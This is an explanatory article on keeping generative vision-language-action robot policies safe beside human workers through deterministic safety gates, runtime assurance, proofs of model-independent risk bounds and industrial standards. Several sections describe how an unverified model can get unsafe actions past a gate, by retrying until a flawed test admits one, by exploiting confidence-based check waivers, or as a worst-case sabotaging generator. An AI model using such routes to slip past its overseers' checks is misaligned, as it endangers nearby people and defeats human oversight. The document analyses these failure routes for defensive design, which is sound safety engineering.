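# Generative Models and Deterministic Safety Layers in Collaborative Robots

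## The two layers and how they are joined

Collaborative robots, most of which are arms, share a workspace with people without a fence between them. For most of their history, engineers programmed their motions in advance, but developers now increasingly use generative models to drive them. These models sample their outputs from a learned distribution, so the same input can produce different outputs, some of them wrong. Sending every output to the motors would be unsafe when a person is within the arm's reach. A common solution is to split the control system into two layers. A generative model generates a candidate motion, and a separate deterministic layer, which always gives the same output for the same input, controls which motions reach the motors.

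### From camera to motor

Suppose a robot arm and the worker beside it both reach for the same metal bracket on a bench. The arm's policy (the program that turns the robot's observations into the actions it attempts) is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the bracket" and outputs robot actions. Whether the arm and the worker's hand collide depends a good deal on timing.

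*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) gives the timing of a comparable set-up, in which a VLA called π0 controls a seven-joint Franka Research 3 arm. The arm takes a new action fifteen times a second, or once every 67 milliseconds. One pass through the VLA takes longer than that, so the model outputs a sequence of 50 future actions, called an action chunk. The arm executes eight of them before switching to a newer chunk. Network traffic to and from the server takes 34 to 40 milliseconds, the model 76 to 80, and data handling another 10 to 20. By the time a new chunk arrives, the arm has taken two or three more actions since the picture used to generate it was captured.

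If a hand enters just after the camera has taken its picture, the arm keeps executing actions that the model computed from a bench with no hand on it. With the figures above, this can last for eight actions plus the delay, about two thirds of a second, in which a hand moving at one metre per second travels some 65 centimetres. Other set-ups act on one picture for longer. In *vla.cpp* (2026), a UR10e, a larger collaborative arm, executed 25 actions over 1.25 seconds and then waited for the next chunk. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) measured the effect of such gaps in simulation. Slowing a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT from 20 actions a second to 5 lengthened the time between its observations from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds, and acting without fresh observations accounted for about 78 percent of the performance it lost at the slower rate.

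A much faster loop runs beneath the policy. Zhang and Deng (2026) write in *Neuro Inspired Robotics* that nearly all such policies output positions, at 5 to 50 per second, and that a joint controller running at up to 1,000 cycles per second turns the gap between the target and actual positions into torque. The Franka Control Interface accepts commands and returns measurements 1,000 times per second, according to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*. Each cycle must finish within a millisecond, and the robot stops after 20 dropped packets in a row, according to the company's *Minimum system and network requirements*. This stop is already a small deterministic safety rule, because it halts the arm when commands arrive too late, whatever they contain.

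The joint controller is fast but not protective because, as Zhang and Deng point out, it cannot distinguish an obstacle from intended contact. If the worker's hand blocks the gripper, the position error grows, which increases the torque, and the arm pushes until something yields or a limit trips. A safety filter therefore naturally belongs between the two loops, where it passes, changes or blocks each proposed action. It can run many times within a single chunk, using its own measurements of the hand's position.

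### What the generative model adds, and how it fails

Engineers use generative models despite these difficulties because a shared bench changes too often for conventional controllers, which follow parameters set beforehand. *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, 2024) surveys what the newer models contribute. They turn loose instructions into plans, infer from a stove knob's appearance that it is meant to be turned, and generate complicated motions directly from images. *A Systematic Review of Safety-Driven Approaches in Human–Robot Collaborative Systems* (Khan, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model can generate likely paths for the worker's hand, which allows the arm to give way before there is an emergency.

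The same models go wrong in at least three ways. One is sampling variation. Many current policies, including diffusion and flow-matching policies, start from random noise and turn it step by step into motion. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) describes runs of one trained VLA in one scene that differed only in the starting noise. Some succeeded and others failed, because small early differences fed back through the observations and grew. Averaging over many runs does not remove the effect. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the average success rate still varied noticeably across ten repetitions of the whole test, even though the simulated scenes were fixed and only the noise in the VLA changed.

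Results on a physical arm vary in the same way. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports tests in which the same trained policy attempted the same ten object placements twice. Excluding pairs of tests with no successes, the second attempt succeeded in 39 of the 56 cases where the first had succeeded, and in 23 of the 44 where the first had failed. The outcome therefore changed in 40 of 100 cases. Sampling may not explain all of these changes, since a real arm and a real object never return to exactly the same state.

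Performance drops more in situations unlike those in the training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution states. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies disturbances such as distracting objects and dropped actions to simulated manipulation tasks, and the VLAs kept only 50 to 65 percent of their undisturbed success rate. The effect depends heavily on the type of change. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that lighting changes had little effect on six models, but that their success averaged 58 percent when the camera moved and 60 percent when the robot itself changed. In a workshop, somebody bumping into the camera mount would be enough to alter the relation between image and geometry on which every action depends. Even the most robust model, which averaged 85 percent across all disturbances, fell to 71 percent under camera changes.

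A safety layer could rely on a policy to signal its own mistakes if the policy's confidence were well calibrated. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define calibration as a match between reported confidence and actual success. A calibrated robot should complete 80 percent of the trials on which it reports 80 percent confidence. They found systematic over- and underconfidence in different dimensions of the robot's actions. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, tested the weaker requirement that confidence rank failures below successes. On 100 held-out simulated runs, the confidence of a model named OpenVLA scored 0.45 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so a monitor that relied on it would have done no better than guessing. Further training on successes and failures raised the score to 0.74, though average task success fell from 58 to 55 percent.

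All of these are task failures, such as a missed grasp, and the simulated benchmarks contain no people, so the results do not give an accident rate. They still show that the policy's output is poor evidence of whether its next motion is safe.

### Randomness is not the same as error

Removing randomness makes a generative policy repeatable, but the policy can still repeat a mistake. In Godwin's experiment, OpenVLA used deterministic decoding, so it always output its most probable action, yet it failed 257 of 500 simulated runs.

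The converse holds too: a random output can be perfectly well bounded. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the simplest device for doing this, a clamp:

σ(u) = max(−1, min(1, u))

The result lies between −1 and 1 for any input u, so this bound can be verified without knowing how u was produced or how often it is wrong. Khan and colleagues are right that randomness makes a generative model harder to certify, but it need not hinder certification of the component that limits the model's output.

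A clamp on each command is not enough to protect the worker, though. Bajcsy and Fisac explain why in *Human-AI Safety* (2024): an action that breaks no rule now can carry a machine into a state from which harm is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues picture a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, and no braking can save it. They therefore separate the states that violate no limit at present from the smaller set of safe states, from which the machine can still avoid a violation. For straight-line motion towards a fixed obstacle at distance d, with a greatest deceleration a, the boundary is a speed of

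v = √(2ad)

An arm that brakes at 5 metres per second squared may move at 1 metre per second when the obstacle is 10 centimetres away, but only at 0.5 metres per second when it is 2.5 centimetres away. The formula leaves out reaction time and the movement of the worker's hand. Designers account for movement with reachable sets. A reachable set contains every position that a person or robot could occupy within a given time, under stated limits on how they move. If the arm can stop before its reachable set meets the worker's, the motion may proceed.

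### The Simplex architecture

The pattern of an untrusted controller under a trusted guard is older than generative robotics. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) sought to introduce new control software into a machine while it was running, and demonstrated their method on a chemical vapour deposition system used to make semiconductors. Simplex keeps both the old software and the new, because the new may perform better but may also contain undiscovered faults. An unverified controller operates the machine, a verified one serves as a fallback, and a switching rule determines which has control.

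Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with sorting. The system pairs a fast sorting program that nobody can verify with bubble sort, which is slow but verified. The fast program can rearrange the list but cannot add, delete or alter items, and it has a time limit. The system then checks that the list is in order, which takes one pass through it. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses bubble sort instead. The combined system always sorts correctly, however badly the fast program performs, and it is usually fast.

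Control is harder than sorting because there is often no way to check that a command is correct. Sha's switching rule asks for less. It checks the state that the command would lead to, and admits the command if the fallback could still keep the machine stable from there. Otherwise it rejects the command. The Boeing 777 follows this logic: its sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler second controller, based on control laws from the 747, can handle. For the arm at the bench the fallback is braking to a stop, and the rule admits the next piece of motion only if the arm could still brake in time afterwards. As long as the arm starts in such a state and the rule works, it never leaves one. (The precise conditions for this argument need a theorem.)

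The fallback does not strictly have to be verified in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) relies on checks during operation instead. Some properties do need proof in every version. According to Sha, designers must prove that the simple component is protected from faults in the complex one, runs on time, and works correctly under all the faults they have assumed. For example, the brakes must still work if a VLA crashes its computer.

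It would be hard to test the VLA thoroughly enough to do without the guard. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate that after n hours of testing without a failure, and with no other knowledge of the system, the odds of another n hours without failure are about even. Supporting the rate expected of critical aircraft systems, one failure in a billion hours, would take some 115,000 years of testing. Even if a factory arm is held to a lower standard, the difficulty remains, because developers retrain these models often and each new version weakens the old evidence. Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying the guard, by contrast, gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and does not have to be repeated when the main controller changes.

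### Switch, correct or slow down

Engineers now use the term "runtime assurance" for the wider practice of monitoring an unverified controller and overriding it when needed to keep it safe.

Simplex switches control from an unverified controller to a verified one. Its clearest success is in aviation, where the unverified controller is a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before its automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up. This manoeuvre is fixed and simple, so engineers could verify it beforehand. The drawback is that switching is abrupt. At the bench, the arm brakes hard every time the worker's hand comes close. Near the boundary of the safe states,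 control can also switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out the machinery.

A gentler method has the filter choose, at each step, the safe command closest to the one the policy proposed. The filter often uses a control barrier function, whose value is non-negative in safe states, and keeps the robot in those states by limiting how fast the value can fall. The arm then moves around the hand and continues. The corrections are smooth, but they take more computation than a switch and depend on a good mathematical model of how the robot moves.

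Swerving may also take the arm to a position that no demonstration covered, where a learned policy becomes unreliable. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) avoids this by keeping the policy's chosen path and changing only the speed. The arm slows or stops as the hand approaches and resumes when the hand has gone, so little changes for the policy except the timing. Such a filter cannot steer the arm around an obstacle, so the arm must wait if the hand stays in its path.

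### The principle, and what to ask of it

In March 2026, Khan and colleagues described the general principle as a separation of concerns, in which generative models supply adaptation and prediction while deterministic layers and runtime filters guarantee the hard safety limits "even when generative outputs are stochastic or incorrect". They set this as a requirement for future systems, but it is hard to meet. They note that control barrier functions need precise models of both robot and human, which are difficult to obtain outside structured settings. Hobbs and colleagues add that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real system deviates far enough from it, and that even with runtime assurance, some confidence in the main controller is still needed.

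Depending on the safety layer, "safe" may mean that the arm stops before anyone can touch it, or that any contact with a person stays below the limits for injury. Industrial standards recognise both meanings. Neither covers everything a bystander might care about, such as whether the arm drops a bracket on someone's foot.

Every guarantee also depends on assumptions about how fast a hand can move, how hard the arm can brake, and how old the sensor data may be. Cautious assumptions about people are the easiest to defend, but Bajcsy and Fisac warn that such assumptions often make a machine overly conservative even in ordinary encounters.

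That caution interrupts work, and the lost work can lead to a safety problem. When psychologists studied the fighter-jet system, one pilot expected that a single false pull-up would lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers accordingly ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". Factory staff whose robot arm halts at every passing sleeve have much the same temptation to turn off its safety layer.

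The safety layer may still depend on a learned model for perception. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour simple guards around AI components, concede that it is hard to build guards that do not use AI to perceive their surroundings. Suppose the filter at the bench gets the position of the worker's hand from a neural network. If the network misses the hand, the filter computes that the path is clear and passes the command, as its verified rules require.

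## When the safety guarantee does not depend on the generative model

A factory that puts a safety filter between a VLA and a robot arm will want to install the next version of the VLA without repeating the whole safety argument. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is possible. They call the model the generator and the component that admits or rejects its actions the gate. Their paper is a draft (version 0.5) with theorems and no experiments, and covers only a single gate on a single path to the motors. It is still useful for judging real systems because its conditions are exact enough to check and one common way of screening a model's actions fails them.

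### Retrying until something passes

Robots increasingly sample several actions and execute only one. *RoboMonkey* (2025) chooses among candidate actions using a learned verifier trained to prefer actions close to those in demonstrations. *DiVeR* (2026) samples several action chunks from a VLA and executes the one that a learned verifier scores highest for carrying out the instruction. These verifiers assess task success, but a safety gate could be built the same way, by testing each proposed action and sampling another from the model whenever the test rejects one.

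Suppose that such a test wrongly admits an unsafe action 5 percent of the time, and that the worker's hand is placed so that everything the VLA proposes is unsafe. The arm should stop. Instead the VLA keeps proposing until something passes. If the test's errors are independent, the probability that it admits at least one of k unsafe actions is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

which is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50. The model does not have to be hostile for this to happen. It only has to produce varied proposals and retry, which is how engineers normally run these models.

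The figures depend on whether the tests err independently. If all the tests err together, retrying leaves the risk at 5 percent, but if no two ever err together, each proposal adds 5 percentage points and the risk reaches certainty at 20 proposals. The risk for a gate that judges every proposal from the same camera image is probably somewhere in between, but its designers would have to show where.

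The error rate of the test also gives little idea of how often an admitted action is unsafe, because that depends on the model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses the same selection problem outside robotics, for a system that picks at random among the candidates its verifier accepts. Let p be the share of proposals that are safe, and suppose that the test admits 95 percent of safe actions and 5 percent of unsafe ones. The unsafe share of what it admits is then

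0.05(1 − p) / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

If 90 percent of a model's proposals are safe, about 0.6 percent of the actions the test admits are unsafe. If only 10 percent are safe, as might happen in an out-of-distribution state, 32 percent of the actions the same test admits are unsafe. A safety argument that relies on this test therefore has to be redone whenever the model changes.

### Certifying a set before the model chooses

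Wan and colleagues reverse the order. Before each decision the gate computes a whole set of actions that it will admit, written Â, and the model may then pick anything in the set. An action is viable if executing it breaks no safety rule and leaves the fallback able to take over afterwards. Which actions are viable depends on the true state x of the robot and its surroundings, so their set is written A_viable(x). The gate fails when

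Â ⊄ A_viable(x)

that is, when the certified set contains even one action that is not viable, whether or not the model picks it.

The braking limit v = √(2ad) gives a simple certified set. With a stationary hand 10 centimetres away, the set contains every speed up to 1 metre per second. The limit stays the same however many speeds the VLA proposes. The measured distance may be wrong, which would make the limit wrong too, but the probability of that error does not increase with the number of proposals.

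A cruder repair is to cap the number of proposals and tighten the test to match. With at most 50 proposals, a test that wrongly admits each unsafe action one time in a thousand keeps the total risk of admitting an unsafe action at or below 5 percent. The tighter test will usually reject more safe actions too, and the 5 percent limit holds only if nobody raises the cap.

### The first theorem

The theorem has three main conditions. The model's output must reach the motors only through the gate, which Wan and colleagues call the no-bypass rule. If g is the action that the model proposes, the robot executes g when g is in Â, and otherwise engages the fallback. The gate must compute Â without relying on unverified content from the model. And the designers must have certified the fallback in advance: provided that no certified set has failed so far, handing over to it keeps the robot safe. This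 certificate may itself be wrong, with a probability of at most η. (A further technical condition on measurability is trivially true when the number of possible actions is finite.)

The first half of the theorem concerns a single decision. Over all possible models,

worst-case P(the robot executes a non-viable proposal) = P(Â ⊄ A_viable(x))

One direction of the proof is immediate. The robot executes only proposals in Â, so if it executes a non-viable one, Â contained a non-viable action. The other direction uses the worst possible model, which has access to the true position of the hand, the sensor noise and the certified set itself. This model proposes a non-viable action whenever the set contains one. The robot then executes a non-viable proposal exactly when the set contains a non-viable action, so the two probabilities are equal. No actual VLA has this access, but allowing for it lets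 the result cover retries, best-of-N selection, retraining and sabotage.

The second half extends this to a run of T decisions. Let α_t be an upper bound on the probability that the certified set fails at step t, whatever the model has done before. Then

P(the robot ever breaks a safety rule) ≤ α_1 + α_2 + … + α_T + η

If every certified set is sound and the design certificate holds, the robot breaks no rule. At each step it either executes a viable action or engages the fallback after an unbroken sequence of sound sets, and the certificate ensures compliance in both cases. A violation therefore requires an unsound set or a design certificate that does not hold, and the probability of at least one such failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. The model's behaviour is not a term in this sum, so replacing the VLA halfway through a run would not change the bound.

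A sound set is necessary and sufficient for a model-independent bound on executing non-viable proposals, but it is only sufficient for safety, because an action outside the viable set has not been certified safe but may still be harmless. A robot with a test-and-retry gate is therefore not necessarily dangerous, but its makers have to justify relying on the model as well as the gate.

The model still determines how much work gets done. If its proposals keep falling outside the safe set, the arm keeps stopping. However, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a policy trained behind a suitable filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind.

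The restriction to one gate matters for a robot with one gate for its arm and another for a moving base, because Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities would have to be recalculated for gates on separate channels. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, go further and argue that no single layer can be enough for robots and software agents run by language models. In their example, a caregiver sends a care robot to three rooms. The robot's plan can be checked for rest periods before the robot senses anything, but whether a room is open to it can be checked only after the sensors have reported, and whether its motion is under control only while it moves. They propose a separate layer for each check and multiply the conditional probabilities that the layers hold, so three layers at 99 percent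 each would give about 97 percent overall.

The two positions are compatible if it is clear what "safe" covers. Wan and colleagues define a violation as any state the designers have forbidden, and a gate on a robot arm can enforce distance and speed limits without information about rest periods.

### Where the remaining risk sits

The gate works from an estimate of the state, which should be a region that very probably contains the true state. For example, the estimate might place the hand between 8 and 12 centimetres away. Wan and colleagues have the gate admit only actions that are viable at every state in the region. For the braking arm, this means using the nearest distance, 8 centimetres, which lowers the speed limit from 1 metre per second to 0.89. In this design, a more precise sensor would raise the limit again without changing the bound on the robot's risk.

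The risk then splits into three terms:

P(the robot ever breaks a safety rule) ≤ Γ + (ε_1 + … + ε_T) + η

Γ is the probability that the true state falls outside the estimated region at any time during the run. Each ε_t is the probability, given the region, that the gate admits something it should have rejected. η is the design-time risk, which covers the fallback and the rest of the advance certificate.

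The middle term is the dangerous one because it accumulates with every action. An arm that takes 15 actions a second takes 54,000 an hour. If a randomised check in the gate had a one-in-a-million chance of error on each action, the bound would grow by 5.4 percentage points every hour, and by 43 over an eight-hour shift. The true value may be lower, but a safety case needs a small upper bound.

If a deterministic gate computes the action set by a fixed procedure that always keeps it within the actions viable throughout the region, every ε_t is exactly zero and the bound shrinks to Γ + η. Engineers need to prove the procedure correct only once. The strongest reason for making the safety layer deterministic is that all the statistical risk moves into the state estimate, where there are established methods for controlling it.

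Determinism alone does not achieve this, though. The faulty test in the retry example can be a fixed threshold on a sensor reading, with no randomness. It is faulty because it treats the candidates separately, which amounts to relying on fifty 95-percent intervals at once. All fifty hold with probability 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, which is the complement of the 0.92 failure rate. Wan and colleagues warn of the same mistake in state estimation. Thirteen independent 95-percent intervals, one for each of thirteen measured quantities, contain the whole state only 51 percent of the time. The region has to cover all the quantities jointly for the whole run.

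Older designs are special cases of the bound. Simplex, with one proposal per step, exact knowledge of the state and a deterministic switching rule, has Γ = 0 and ε = 0, so only η remains. Filters based on control barrier functions also define a set of admissible commands, so retries do not weaken their guarantee as long as the state is known and the model of the robot is correct. In aviation, the standards body ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative or complement to design-time assurance in its practice F3269-21. The bound still requires design-time work, but shifts it from the complex model to the much simpler fallback and the calculations around it.

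### How the model gets back into the argument

A gate can lose its independence through small conveniences. To avoid needless stops, for example, engineers might let it skip the check whenever the VLA reports high confidence. Commands from a model that always reports full confidence would then reach the motors unchecked, so no bound below 100 percent would hold for every model. The waiver is a problem even if the model isn't malicious. In Godwin's test, OpenVLA's confidence was no better than chance at ranking failures below successes, so a waiver based on it would have skipped the check more or less at random.

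The model's suggestions are harmless if they can only remove actions from the certified set. For example, a gate may allow only certified actions that the VLA has also listed as useful. The safety guarantee depends on the set staying sound for every possible suggestion.

Calibration can also make the safety guarantee depend on the generative model again, though less visibly. Engineers often measure a predictor's errors on recorded runs and leave a margin that would have covered, say, 95 percent of them. The recordings come from a robot under one particular policy. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well such a margin holds when the policy changes. Their filter used a learned model of how simulated robots move, with a margin set to cover 95 percent of the model's errors. On fresh runs of the original policy, the margin covered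 94 to 96 percent. On other trained policies for simulated quadrotors, coverage fell as low as 3 percent.

They traced the failure to recordings in which the policy's actions had hardly varied independently of the state. The learned model could not separate the effect of a motor command from everything that usually accompanied it, and for one of the four motors it estimated the wrong sign for the effect. Recalculating the margin on data from the new policy restored coverage, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13, which left the filter too little room to act on some constraints. Recording more varied actions in the first place worked better and brought typical coverage on the quadrotors to between 88 and 96 percent.

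In the theorem, such an error belongs to η, which has to hold for every model. Kushwaha and Biron's own remedy drops that requirement. They fix one policy and one filter, run 300 fresh simulated episodes, and certify the pair if no more than 8 are unsafe. The certificate is sound, but any update to the policy invalidates it, and 300 new episodes are much harder to run next to a person than in simulation.

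People add a complication that quadrotors do not, because they react to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car and a pedestrian. Data on people crossing in front of a slow car do not describe how people cross in front of one that accelerates, so a margin calibrated under the old policy may be wrong under the new one. The paper's method bounds how far people's paths can shift for a given change in the robot's actions and widens the margin accordingly. This suits a series of small updates, but replacing the policy altogether could make the margin very wide. Wan and colleagues similarly object that the method in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) certifies a filter from simulated runs of one complete system, so the certificate does not by itself extend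 to other models.

A reachable set based only on a maximum speed for the worker's hand avoids this problem. As long as no hand exceeds that speed, the set is valid whatever the arm does and whichever VLA controls it. However, the set is larger, so the arm must move more slowly.

### A hand behind a box

The first theorem assumes that the gate can produce a set that is both sound and useful, but sometimes the sensors don't provide enough information for this. Suppose a box on the bench blocks the camera's view, and the VLA proposes to swing the arm past it at full speed. The swing is viable if nothing is behind the box, but not if the worker's hand is there.

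Let α be the largest acceptable probability that the gate certifies a non-viable action when the hand is there. Let β be the probability that it refuses the swing when nothing is there. Finally, let δ measure how well the sensors separate the two cases. It is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two cases give to any event the gate could observe. At δ = 0 the readings look the same either way, and at δ = 1 they always reveal the truth. The second theorem is

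α + β + δ ≥ 1

With the hand there, the gate admits the swing with probability at most α. Taking the hand away changes the probability of anything the gate does by at most δ, so with nothing there the gate admits the swing with probability at most α + δ. That probability is 1 − β by definition, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which rearranges to α + β ≥ 1 − δ.

If δ is 0.1, an observer who considers the two cases equally likely can guess correctly at most 55 percent of the time. If α is held to 0.01, β must be at least 0.89, so the gate refuses a safe swing at least 89 percent of the time. For the gate to admit the swing 95 percent of the time at the same risk, the sensors would need to provide a δ of at least 0.94. A cleverer rule or a larger neural network inside the gate would not change these limits, because the proof applies however the gate decides.

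More images can help if each one carries some information. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, gives an exact threshold for a simple case with Gaussian noise and one kind of violation. A gate can keep both kinds of error to 5 percent only if the two cases lie at least 3.29 standard deviations apart. The bench's stricter limits of 1 percent risk and 5 percent refusals require 3.97 standard deviations. A δ of 0.1 corresponds to a quarter of a standard deviation. Separation grows with the square root of the number of independent images, so the gate would need around 250 of them, or 17 seconds at 15 images a second. If the box hides the hand completely and the camera cannot move, δ is zero and no number of images is enough.

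Telling two cases apart may not be enough to certify an action. An example in the companion paper translates to a sensor that measures left-right position but not depth, with a safety limit that depends on both. Enough measurements will easily distinguish two positions that differ in both respects, but the gate still cannot certify any action subject to that limit, because the depth could be anything. A designer who only wanted to distinguish the two positions would put the whole sensing budget into the left-right measurement. For certifying actions, the best split in the example is 63 percent for left-right position and the rest for depth.

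People can also be hard to interpret even when sensors detect them clearly. In Hu's simulation, a car had to infer whether someone crossing the road was on foot or on a much faster Segway. An adversary learned to move in a way that kept the car's estimate near even odds.

### Working with the ambiguity

The theorem rules out using inadequate sensors to settle the question at runtime, but it still allows the bench to be used. Wan and colleagues list the remaining options.

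The designers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example with a panel that keeps hands out of the space behind the box. If the safety case covers the panel, the gate no longer has to account for a hand there.

Failing that, the arm can restrict itself to actions that are safe in both cases. Suppose that it passes 10 centimetres from the edge of the box, and that a hidden hand could come out towards it at speed h. The arm has to stop before the two meet, which gives a greatest speed of

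v = √(h² + 2ad) − h

With h at 1 metre per second and the same brakes as before, the arm may move at up to 0.41 metres per second, compared with 1 metre per second for a stationary obstacle at that distance. Reaction time would lower both figures. The arm applies this limit without needing to detect whether a hand is there.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, built a filter on this idea for mobile robots. It assumes an obstacle could be anywhere in a hidden region, expands the region at an assumed top speed, and requires that a backup manoeuvre stay clear of it. They tested it on small wheeled robots at a blind crossing, where a wall hid the second robot. With a conventional filter that considered only visible obstacles, the first robot reacted too late and collided. The new filter steered it away before the other robot came into view.

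The calculation took under 5 milliseconds per update, but in the most crowded simulations the filter completed only 86 percent of runs with one type of robot and 70 percent with another. The other runs ended in a collision or with no admissible command. The accompanying theorem rules out both outcomes, but under stricter conditions than the software checks. It requires the backup manoeuvre to be safe at every instant, whereas the software checks only a sample of instants. It also requires the robot to still have a safe backup each time a new observation changes which regions are hidden.

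Industrial practice has followed the same principle for years. Clara Vu, then chief technology officer of the safety-sensor company Veo Robotics, described its system for robot cells in a trade article, *Advanced vision and the future of robot safety in manufacturing* (2020). The system counts a space as empty only if the sensors can detect something behind it. It classifies all other space as occupied or unknown, and treats unknown space as occupied. The rule covers a worker who reaches into a spot hidden from every sensor, or whose dark jeans may reflect too little infrared light to register. It also reduces the robot's working room, because the arm and the parts it carries continually block the sensors' view of the space around them.

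When no action is safe in both cases, the arm must brake, which is tolerable as long as it does not happen constantly.

Designers have another option if they do not insist on safety in every case that the sensors cannot exclude. They can accept a known amount of risk, but by the second theorem this helps little when sensing is weak, because each percentage point of added risk reduces refusals by at most one percentage point. With δ at 0.1, raising the permitted risk from 1 to 10 percent, far more than is acceptable beside a person, would still leave the gate refusing the safe swing at least 80 percent of the time.

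## Industrial robot standards: what the safety layer must do

The theorems of Wan and colleagues bound the risk, but designers must still decide how much of it is acceptable. For industrial arms, published standards settle much of that question by specifying which protective functions an installation needs, how often those functions may fail, and how close a moving arm may come to a person.

### The documents

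The central standard is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that Part 1 applies to robot manufacturers and Part 2 to system integrators, the firms that build a robot into a workplace. *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025) describes the US version, R15.06-2025, as an adaptation of both parts.

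The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) deals with people and robots sharing a workspace. Control Design and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* both report that the 2025 revision absorbed the specification's requirements. But ISO (2025) describes Part 2 as complementing the specification, and ANSI's *Collaborative Industrial Robotic Package* still includes the 2016 text with the two new parts. An integrator starting work now would follow the 2025 editions, while much of the research on collaborative arms continues to cite the specification.

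The new editions also replace the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". IDEC, a maker of industrial safety equipment, quotes the definition as "an application that contains one or more collaborative tasks". The change matters because the same arm can be harmless with a padded gripper and dangerous with a blade. An arm is not collaborative by itself, and the integrator has to show that the whole application is safe, including the gripper, the workpiece and the layout of the bench.

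*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) summarises the four ways of working together that the specification recognises. The robot may stand still under power while a person is in the shared space, or move only when a person guides it by hand. In speed and separation monitoring (SSM), it adapts its speed to the person's distance. In power and force limiting (PFL), it may touch people only gently. One application can combine these modes. The controller that Gleirscher and Calinescu designed for a British welding cell stops the arm if it and the operator would otherwise use the workbench at the same time. It switches the arm to PFL when the arm brings a part to the workbench while the operator is approaching, and to SSM when someone enters the guarded area around the cell.

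### Safety functions and performance levels

Each of these protections depends on one or more safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, repeats the standard definition: a function intended to achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. At the bench, one safety function might be "stop the arm before it reaches a person who has crossed the scanner's boundary". The function includes everything between the event and the safe state, from the scanner through the logic to the brakes.

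Standards grade safety functions by performance level, from a (the least reliable) to e. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, Part 2 requires level d by default for the reduced-speed function and the protective stop, which a sensor triggers, but only level c for the emergency stop, which a person triggers.

ISO 13849-1 defines these levels by the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the safety function unable to act when needed. Level d requires a probability below one in a million, equivalent to an average of less than one such failure in 114 years of continuous operation. Level c permits up to three in a million.

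Single components rarely achieve this, so designers usually build level d functions with two channels, either of which can stop the arm. Suppose that each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, ten times too often, and that self-tests find a dead channel within an eight-hour shift. The probability that both fail independently in the same shift is

(8 × 10⁻⁵)² = 6.4 × 10⁻⁹

or 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. In practice the pair does worse, because an overheated cabinet or a faulty power supply can disable both channels at once. If 2 percent of failures are of this shared kind, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 250 times as much as the independent failures but still good enough for level d.

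The self-tests matter just as much. Without them, each channel would have a 58 percent chance of failing unnoticed within ten years. Over that time, the pair would average about four dangerous failures per million hours, which is too many even for level c. Designers therefore have to show how much redundancy a function has, what share of dangerous faults its diagnostics detect, and how well the channels are protected from failures with a shared cause.

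### Why a sampled network fits badly

These methods work well for relays and processors, which fail at random and can be replaced. When a neural network mistakes a gloved hand for a part, no component has broken. Engineers call this a systematic failure, one that results from the design and recurs under the same conditions until someone changes the design.

Running two copies of the same network helps little here because both will misread the same glove, so the share of these failures common to both is close to 100 percent rather than 2 percent. TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted and published as an Indian standard, lists ways to make redundant networks differ, including separate development teams, training data, sensors and hardware. These differences should reduce shared errors, but designers would still need evidence of how many remain.

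Random sampling also makes faults harder to detect. A common diagnostic compares the two channels with each other. Two healthy copies of a diffusion policy that start from different noise will produce different motions, so the comparison must either stop the arm frequently or tolerate differences large enough to hide a real fault. Giving both copies the same noise makes the comparison usable again, but it cannot detect a mistake that both copies make.

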